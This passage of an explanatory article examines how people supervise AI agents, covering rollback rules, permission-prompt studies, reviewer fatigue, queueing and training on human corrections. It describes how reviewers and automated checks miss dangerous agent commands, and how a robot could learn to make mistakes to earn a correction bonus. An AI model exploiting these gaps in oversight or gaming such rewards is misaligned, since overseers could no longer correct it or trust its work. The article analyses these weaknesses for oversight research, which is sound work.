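To prove this, let the earliest conflict be step b. The run has to end before step b, so the possible rollback points are 0 through b − 1. Both costs are lowest at the latest of these points, so the best choice is b − 1. In the trip example, b is 5, so the rollback point is 4.

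This argument is sound for its purpose, but it covers only rollbacks that undo everything after a single point. It leaves out the option of undoing step 5 and keeping step 7, which after step 8 in the example would cost 60 euros in fees instead of 100. The rule is therefore not always the cheapest way to adapt. The theorem covers fewer choices than Zhai and colleagues' definition of the problem, which allows the cheaper option because it lets the software carry out any sequence of compensating actions.

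The drawback of selective undoing is that somebody or something has to know which later actions depend on the faulty one. If the agent had ordered a taxi for the flight's arrival time, cancelling only the flight would leave a taxi waiting at the airport. The single-point rule would cancel the taxi too, even if nobody noticed the connection. Selective undoing is therefore better when the agent keeps a reliable record of dependencies, like the task board in *Apodex 1.1*. Without such a record, paying 40 euros to cancel a valid registration may be worth it to avoid missing a conflict.

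### Testing the rollback rule

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. Each task had 12 to 15 steps, and the first compensable action came at step 9. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. Right after the first compensable or irreversible action, the software sent a message that contradicted that action. For example, the agent had just sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

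There were 1,008 runs, 144 for each of seven methods. The table shows the five main ones.

| Method | Quality | Wasted steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Add the message and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 |

The full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the difference in quality could be due to chance. The ratio is partly a result of the test's design. The message always came right after the first hard-to-undo action, so the rule discarded only about one step, while the restart also discarded everything before it.

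The rule has a smaller advantage over restarting when the correction comes late. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a separate set of 8,400 runs, in which a simple program stood in for the language model. When the correction came right after the first hard-to-undo action, restarting wasted about 11 times as many steps as the rule (5.33 against 0.49). When it came after all of those actions, restarting wasted less than 4 times as many (7.67 against 2.10), and all the methods ended up with similar quality.

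The rule wasted fewer steps than the restart but used more tokens, averaging about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000. This is because the count of wasted steps excludes checking and replanning, which also use tokens. In real use, a wasted step might also incur a cancellation fee.

Rolling back is not always worthwhile either. When the message only added a requirement, an agent that carried on did as well as one that followed the rule (3.63 against 3.60), which fits the earlier observation that additions can often leave finished work unchanged. When the message narrowed a requirement, such as the budget, the agent that followed the rule did much better (2.72 against 1.92).

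The results were weaker with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule scored 2.07, which was lower than restarting (2.48) and no better than ignoring the message (2.08). These figures come from only 60 runs per method, but they suggest that a rollback helps only if the agent can plan well afterwards.

The experiment also supports the central claim about reversibility. As the share of idempotent and reversible tools fell from 100% to 25%, the rule's quality score dropped from 3.70 to 2.92. The score of the agent that knew the change from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so the tasks with fewer reversible tools were probably harder. All the tools were simulated, and the experiment did not include airline fees, refused cancellations or seats sold to someone else while the agent was replanning.

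### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In a real market, a wrong correction can cost more than a slow one. On 1 August 2012, an automated system that Knight Capital, a large US stockbroking firm, used to route orders to the exchanges received 212 small customer orders. Over 45 minutes it sent millions of orders into the market and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US financial regulator. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) puts the resulting unwanted positions at "several billion dollars". The firm lost more than $460 million, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015).

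Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller ones. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. But Knight had moved this feature years earlier without retesting the code, so the server kept sending them.

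Most of the delay came from the time it took to notice and understand the problem. Knight ignored dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began. Its staff then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers then also ran the old code and began sending unwanted orders.

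Knight's system made almost 1,500 trades a second on average, or about 4,000 in the 2.72 seconds that a driver typically needs to take over a car. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, though the total also depended on the prices at which it could close its positions. At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

Staff can stop a system before they understand what is wrong, then look for the fault without the losses growing. Stopping first also keeps them from trying a hurried repair on a live system. It would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made, and it would have delayed genuine customers' orders, but those drawbacks were small compared with the loss.

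Even a quick human stop would have come after tens of thousands of trades. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight had no adequate control of this kind, and paid $12 million to settle what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a 2010 market access rule. Knight's system made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. An automatic limit of 1,000 trades per order would have been generous, and at the average rate it would have halted the system within about two and a half minutes.

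## What happens to human review when interventions are frequent?

An approval prompt gives the supervisor time because the agent waits for an answer, whereas Knight Capital's system carried on. But each prompt takes attention, and agents can send many. After answering dozens of prompts, people tend to approve dangerous actions along with safe ones. If they read every request carefully, they may fall behind and leave the agents waiting.

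### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of how well people review an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they answered an agent's permission prompts in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

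The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace most prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports 800 commands that only the check blocked and 6 that only the testers refused. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
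| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed. A person who reviews only what an automated check lets through may therefore add less protection than one would expect from the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

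The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall reflects that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

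The test environment may have affected the results too. Testers could not lose their own files by making a mistake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people who catch one threat look harder for the next.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic published no figures for how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in the study. In the earlier error formula, the study measures h, the share of errors caught, but not f, the share of good decisions overridden, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

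Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the check the default. It designed the check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so testing it on clearly dangerous commands probably favoured it. That could inflate the check's 89%, but it would not explain why people approved so many commands that they should have easily recognised as dangerous. The results don't show how the check performs in real use.

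### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't just accept whatever the agent proposes.

Some of this difference probably comes from how much information each request gives the reviewer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a plan or a comparison of a file before and after a change. A plan also contains more to disagree with, so users may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

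*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Users accepted the risk of automatic approval because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The paper also gives `python3 setup.py` as an example of a short command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

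Claude Code's settings files show the same behaviour. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Frequent prompts can therefore weaken review both because people pay less attention to each prompt and because they arrange to see fewer of them.

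Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes a similar pattern in earlier research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen repeatedly.

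### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. In over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats.

Players also refused many safe commands. For example, 45% refused a harmless command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than one in five safe commands. Seven percent of players approved every prompt.

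Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of the commands that went beyond the task's scope, such as opening a file of passwords. A familiar name fooled players most often. Almost 65% approved `npm run analyze`, which runs a script from the project's settings, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

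The game differed from Anthropic's study in several ways at once.

| | Anthropic's study | Scale X game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | People who chose to play |
| Main activity | A coding task | Judging commands |
| Told to look for threats | No | Yes |
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of all commands |
| Cost of a wrong answer | None | Lost points |
| Share of dangerous commands caught | 13.6% | 66.3% |

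The difference in results could come from any of these, or from the commands themselves. Wauters cautions that real threats are much rarer than those in the game and that players knew it was a test. The two results seem to show how people perform when they expect an attack and when they are busy with something else, as developers at work usually are.

### Why rare dangers are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also appears in radiologists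 and airport screeners.

When targets are rare, people could miss a larger share of them because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items (lower sensitivity) or because they need more evidence before they report a target (a stricter criterion). Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Research consistently finds that rarity mainly changes the criterion, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

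To illustrate the effect of such a change, suppose that a reviewer's impressions of danger follow two bell curves, one for safe commands and one for dangerous commands, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart. This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity, and it stays fixed. The table shows the results for 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, at the two miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found.

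| Reviewer refuses | Dangerous commands approved | Safe commands refused | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On fairly weak evidence (7% missed) | 0.7 | 151 | 152 |
| Only on strong evidence (30% missed) | 3 | 24 | 27 |

The reviewer makes 125 fewer mistakes overall, and interrupts the agent much less, when it demands stronger evidence before refusing a command. This change is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but it also leads the reviewer to approve 2.3 more dangerous commands. It does net harm if each of those is more than about 55 times as bad as refusing a safe command, as deleting a company's database easily would be.

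A shift of this kind might explain part of the decline in Anthropic's study. A tester who has seen 50 safe prompts in a row has good reason to expect another safe one. Fatigue would produce the same decline, so the study can't separate the two. The difference matters because a break may help a tired reviewer but gives no reason to expect more danger. In the game, where threats were common throughout, players also missed more of them towards the end of a run, which suggests that rarity is not the only cause, although the players were also running out of time.

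Rarity probably doesn't account for the whole gap between the study and the game either. In Wolfe's experiment, rarity raised misses by 23 percentage points. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the game's players missed 34%, a gap of more than 50 points. Visual search is also a different task from reading code, so even the idea that rarity raises misses in code review is an inference by analogy.

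Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for long periods, applies more to supervisors who watch an agent than to those who answer its prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that vigilance experiments use brief signals, which a person can miss by looking away. A medical scan stays in view until the radiologist moves on, and an approval prompt stays until the supervisor answers it. Someone who misses the danger in a prompt has therefore usually stopped looking too soon or decided wrongly. A supervisor watching an agent's actions scroll past may miss a danger through a moment's inattention.

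Feedback after each decision also affects people's criterion. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they were told after each answer whether it was right. In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. An agent's user gets uneven feedback. Approving a safe command visibly moves the work along, and refusing one causes a delay, but the harm from a command that secretly copies a password may never become visible. This may teach users to approve more readily than they should.

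The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped, which was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also produced more false alarms. Since forcing slower answers didn't help, making users wait a few seconds before they can click "approve" may not help them catch more errors.

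### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Anthropic's study covers single sessions, while *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public GitHub records to follow reviewers for up to seven months in 2025. It examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in that time. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The review comes after the agent has finished a piece of work, so it is a larger decision than answering an approval prompt.

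Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% less often, and 20% did not change. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

The rise in approvals of agents' changes may not mean that the agents improved. Yu and colleagues found that the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas improving agents should have made the date matter more. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. The same reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone, since approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

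Yu and colleagues conclude that habit is the most likely cause of the rise in approvals, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But good code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so fewer comments do not prove less careful reading. The researchers did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that more approvals would be reasonable if it had improved. The records show that reviewers' behaviour drifts over months, but not how many faulty changes they let through.

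### The ironies of automation

Overseeing a machine for a long time may also weaken the skills that oversight requires. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that as a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. Yet the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill and knowledge matter most.

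Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, users have to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check facts and try to foresee harm all at once, while the agent produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them. People respond by taking shortcuts. Even experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. The more work people leave to the agent, the less they practise the skills they would need to find its mistakes.

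People who take these shortcuts can be wrong and still feel confident. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), participants ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault, so they missed defects that caused no visible error. Similarly, a researcher might check that the trip agent's hotel booking has a confirmation number without checking that its dates match the flight.

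Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem can reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review harder.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they learned to judge results from search engines. A search engine gives people something to evaluate, they say, while with an agent they must authorise actions in a plan already under way, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Some adaptation does seem to occur. Anthropic's earlier data showed that experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Whether they interrupt at the right moments is unknown.

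The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for loss of attention. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' self-reports and on early results from other activities, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how well someone supervises agents after a year of practice. The fall over 50 prompts in Anthropic's study also happened much too quickly for skills to have faded.

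Still, the irony and the research on rare targets both suggest that h may fall as e does. A better agent makes dangerous mistakes less often, so its supervisor has less practice at dealing with them and can end up catching a smaller share of the agent's errors.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

People increasingly supervise several agents at once. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction time, which they call interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot going again.

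fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a conference organiser uses AI agents to arrange the speakers' travel. Each agent can work for 18 minutes before it needs attention, and each request takes the organiser 3 minutes. While one agent works, the organiser can handle six others, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 18 ÷ 3 + 1 = 7. Each agent needs 3 minutes out of every 21, a seventh of the organiser's time.

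Doubling the neglect time to 36 minutes would raise the fan-out to 13, and so would halving the interaction time to 1.5 minutes. However, the two times are connected, and Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may run longer only because it needs much more elaborate instructions, which can cancel the benefit. Neglect time can also be a misleading target because a designer can increase it by making the robot slower, without getting any more work done.

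The formula gives an upper limit, and the real fan-out is usually lower. A person supervising more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes longer. If the organiser needs 5 minutes per request because they have to reread what each agent has been doing, the fan-out drops from 7 to 4.6. There may also be too little work for that many agents. With only six speakers coming, a seventh agent would have nothing to do.

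The agents' requests also have to be evenly spaced. If they are, six of the seven agents are working at any moment while the organiser deals with the seventh. If the working and handling times instead vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), requests sometimes overlap. On average, only 4.9 agents are then working, and each request takes 7.8 minutes from arrival to completion instead of 3. The organiser is still idle 18% of the time, because sometimes no agent has a request.

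Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses activity time instead of neglect time. Activity time is the period in which a robot keeps working on its last instruction. An agent that can run for hours without help may still need a check every few minutes if it handles payments. A company that calculates fan-out from how long its agents can keep working will assign too many agents to each supervisor.

### How frequent requests turn into delay

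The organiser may also receive requests from many more agents, run by different colleagues. A simple queue shows how quickly the waits then grow. Suppose the reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour, or one every 3 minutes on average, and a new request finds N others ahead of it, including the one in progress. Its average time to completion, T, is the time needed for all of them plus itself:

T = (N + 1) ÷ 20

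The average number of requests in the system also equals the arrival rate, r, multiplied by the average time that each one spends there, so N = r × T. Substituting this into the first equation gives

T = 1 ÷ (20 − r)

with T in hours. At 15 requests an hour, T is a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. At 19 an hour, it is a full hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average number ahead of a new request | Average time per request, waiting included |
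|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 60 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When requests increase by about a quarter, from 15 an hour to 19, the average time from request to decision becomes five times as long. The reviewer could handle 20 requests an hour if they came at regular intervals, but they come in bursts. At 19 an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and has little time to clear a backlog before the next burst.

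The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary widely around the 3-minute average, following an exponential distribution. One reviewer answers requests in order of arrival and does not speed up or slow down over time, and no agent gives up waiting. The results are long-run averages. At 19 requests an hour, the queue would take days to reach them, so waits would be shorter if the reviewer started each morning with no backlog.

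Other assumptions change the figures but not the pattern. If every request took exactly 3 minutes, the averages would be 7.5 minutes at 15 requests an hour and 31.5 minutes at 19. If the requests came from a few agents that each stop until they get an answer, the queue could never be longer than the number of agents. The delays would then leave agents idle, as they did for the organiser with seven.

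Even a conscientious reviewer under this pressure will find it very tempting to hurry. By spending 2 minutes on each request instead of 3, they could handle 30 an hour, and at 19 requests an hour the average time to an answer would drop from 60 minutes to about 5.5. If they read carefully instead, the agents wait, and an answer that was right when the request arrived may be out of date by the time they give it. This may be happening to the code reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones, and Yu and colleagues suggest a growing backlog as one explanation.

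Small differences between agents can have a large effect on the queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and the second for 29.6%. At 50 cases an hour each, the first would send the reviewer 19.6 requests an hour and the second 14.8. Requests would take an average of two and a half hours for the first system and under 12 minutes for the second.

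Because of these waits, a good schedule leaves some of the reviewer's time free. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of several people controlling robots together suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. At 15 requests an hour, the average stays at 12 minutes because the reviewer is idle for a quarter of the day, so a manager who fills that time by assigning more agents would make the waits longer.

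### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that Anthropic's staff supervise in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. Agent hours first overtook human hours in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

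The ratio depends on how the company counted. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) explains that the company added each agent working in parallel to the total, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1.

Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. This could mean that reviewers cannot keep up, but it does not prove there was a harmful queue, because agents also wait while users are in meetings or thinking about their answers. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle time may matter very little unless the agent's task is urgent.

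The amount of text is harder to dismiss. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything that their agents produced in a week, at 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
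| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

An engineer could not read all of the output even by reading for all 168 hours of the week. Ten hours of reading a week would cover about 2% of it. Nobody needs to read every word, since much of the output is probably routine, but the engineer has to decide which 2% to read, often with only the agent's own summary as a guide. Reading at full speed also leaves no time to check anything.

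Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, planning work for them and monitoring what they do. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and it was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. Some have set up an agent to sort requests from other agents. These figures all come from one unusual company, which builds the agents and encourages its staff to use them for everything, so other workplaces may face much lighter loads.

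The agents also do little to show which requests matter most. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. If a reviewer answers requests in order of arrival, a request to confirm a file name can therefore delay a question about a payment.

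## What does an agent learn from being overridden?

An override fixes one run, and the agent may make the same mistake in the next. It learns from a correction only if somebody trains it on the correction or adds the correction to the text it reads. Depending on the method, the agent can learn to do the task better, but also to make mistakes that bring a person to help, or to avoid supervision.

### Three ways to train on a correction

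Suppose a robot keeps pushing a plug against the edge of a socket until a supervisor takes over for two seconds and lines it up. The simplest way to use the recording is imitation, in which developers add the supervisor's actions to the robot's training examples, each paired with the situation in which the supervisor took it. They can also mark the moments just before the takeover as bad, which works even if the correction was clumsy, as long as the supervisor stepped in at the right time. Or they can give both the robot's and the supervisor's actions to a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which estimates how good each action was from later successes and failures.

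The early methods relied on imitation. When a robot trained only on demonstrations drifts slightly off the demonstrated path, it reaches situations that no demonstration covers and makes further errors. DAgger (2011) addressed this by letting the robot act and having an expert supply the right action for the situations it actually reaches. According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, this kind of feedback reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear, so doubling the length of a task doubles the error instead of quadrupling it.

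*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods that followed. HG-DAgger (2018) let the person decide when to take over. Sirius (2023) also used each takeover as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot, and weighted the training data accordingly. RLIF (2023) gave the robot a negative reward when a takeover began, so the person's actions no longer had to be nearly optimal. HIL-SERL (2024) let people take over during reinforcement learning, and stored their corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

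The newer methods are not always better. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training on corrections in two simulated household tasks. Each method had four rounds of 25 corrected runs, with retraining after each round. The table shows how often the robot then completed the task alone.

| Training | Open a fridge and pick up a radio | Pick and place strawberries |
|---|---|---|
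| No corrections | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Copy demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Copy everything, with more weight on corrections (Sirius) | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Copy everything, including the robot's own actions | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Leave the robot's policy alone and train an add-on to adjust its actions | 19.6% | 46.8% |

On the strawberry task, copying everything made the robot much worse than it was without corrections, probably because its own mistakes became training examples. Across all eight tasks, six of them on real robots, HG-DAgger raised the average success rate from 25.6% to 93.9%. Adding 100 ordinary demonstrations instead of 100 corrected runs raised it only to 58.3%. Corrections concentrate on situations where the robot fails, while much of a full demonstration covers steps it can already do.

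Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a robot insert plugs into sockets and allowed each method two hours of human work. HG-DAgger raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, their own add-on network raised it to 53.3%, and HIL-SERL reached only 3.3%. Yet HIL-SERL averaged 83.7% across the five tasks that Lin and colleagues tested. Results evidently depend heavily on the amount of training and the difficulty of the task, so a method's rank in one paper is weak evidence of its rank in another.

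### Learning the wrong reason

The add-on network in the plug experiment learns the difference between the person's action and the robot's, and adds this difference to the robot's next actions. Guo and colleagues prove that giving the network the robot's intended action as an input would remove the benefit of learning only the difference. The label is the human action minus the robot's action, so a network that receives the robot's action can cancel it out, and then has to learn the person's whole action from a few examples.

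In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the robot succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 95% with the add-on. When the add-on also received the robot's intended action, the success rate fell to 40%. The add-on that did badly in Ai and colleagues' comparison also received this input, which may explain its results, though the researchers suggest that some of the corrections were too large for it to learn.

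Software agents can misread a correction in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains the trip agent on the researcher's change from a Monday flight to a Sunday one. If the training example leaves out the organisers' email, nothing in it connects the change to the Monday workshop. The agent may learn that people prefer Sunday flights and book an unnecessary hotel night for the next traveller.

### How good are people's corrections?

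In Ai and colleagues' two simulated tasks, a person decided only when to start and stop the corrections, and a motion-planning program carried them out. Imitation should work well when the expert is a program like this, but people's own corrections are often less precise. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how much less precise they are in the study that introduced Q-OIL.

Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned through HIL-SERL. People controlled about 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained to the goal.

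Before people stepped in, the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. They did not seem to be reacting to single bad actions, since the robot's actions were, by the reference policy's estimate, about as good then as at other times. A program based on recent progress identified 61% of interventions in unseen data, compared with 45% for one based on poor actions. But only 17.5% of the progress program's predictions were right, so the timing of interventions remains hard to predict, as it was for users of the web-browsing agent.

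This delay is a problem for methods that penalise the moments just before a takeover. If a robot grips a part badly and the supervisor waits ten steps to see whether it recovers, the penalty falls on the tenth step, which may have been a reasonable attempt to recover.

To measure the quality of a correction, the researchers used a ratio:

suboptimality = steps to the goal after the action ÷ steps to the goal after the best action

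A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. People's corrections averaged 3.16, while their full demonstrations averaged 1.91. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from its goal, a correction with the average score would leave it about 63 steps away. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than it was when they began. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

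These scores may be somewhat unfair to the participants. They are based on the reference policy's own strategy, so a person who grasps an object from the left can score too low if the policy would grasp it from the right. The participants also had to steer a simulated arm with a desktop controller while watching two camera views, and people may correct more skilfully when they can see and touch a real robot. Still, a robot that closely imitates such corrections will learn some poor actions.

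### Keeping the bonus away from the mistake

Q-OIL uses corrections as hints about what to try. During reinforcement learning, each action a person chose earns a small bonus on top of the task reward. The bonus leads the robot to explore similar actions, and later successes and failures determine whether it keeps them. A light imitation term also makes the robot more likely to copy the corrections.

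A bonus can also raise the value of earlier actions, including mistakes. A reinforcement-learning algorithm calculates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. If a mistake prompts a person to take over, and a bonus is available after the takeover, the mistake itself gains value. The robot could then learn to make mistakes in order to be corrected.

For example, suppose a correct action is worth 5 and a mistake is worth only slightly less, 4.5, because a person usually repairs the damage. The correction earns a bonus of 1 at the next step, which the algorithm multiplies by a discount factor, γ, of 0.9. The mistake then appears to be worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.4, so the robot chooses it over the correct action.

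Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value:

task value = task reward + γ × task value of the next step

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × task value of the next step

The robot learns to choose actions with a high optimistic value. A corrected action receives its bonus, but the mistake before it does not, because both formulas use only the task value for what comes next. In the example, the mistake stays at 4.5 and the correct action at 5.

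Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the separation by removing it. Without it, on a simple navigation task, the bonus inflated the value of every place the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before it reached the goal. In simulated robot tasks, the version without the separation got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable across a fifty-fold range of bonus sizes.

The bonus should fade as the robot improves, because people intervene less and a smaller share of the training data includes it. But a supervisor who keeps correcting a competent robot out of personal preference will keep rewarding it for doing the task the supervisor's way.

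In two simulated tasks with four human supervisors, Q-OIL outperformed the other methods and needed fewer interventions. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning without the bonus never succeeded. The robot needed 17 takeovers during training with Q-OIL and 36 with the other method. These real-robot results are less certain than the simulated ones because they come from few training runs.

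The quality of the corrections may explain why Q-OIL beat HG-DAgger here, even though HG-DAgger did so well in Ai and colleagues' simulations. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the people with simulated experts of varying skill, HG-DAgger was competitive if the experts were perfect, and Q-OIL had its largest advantage with the weakest experts.

### Handing control back promptly

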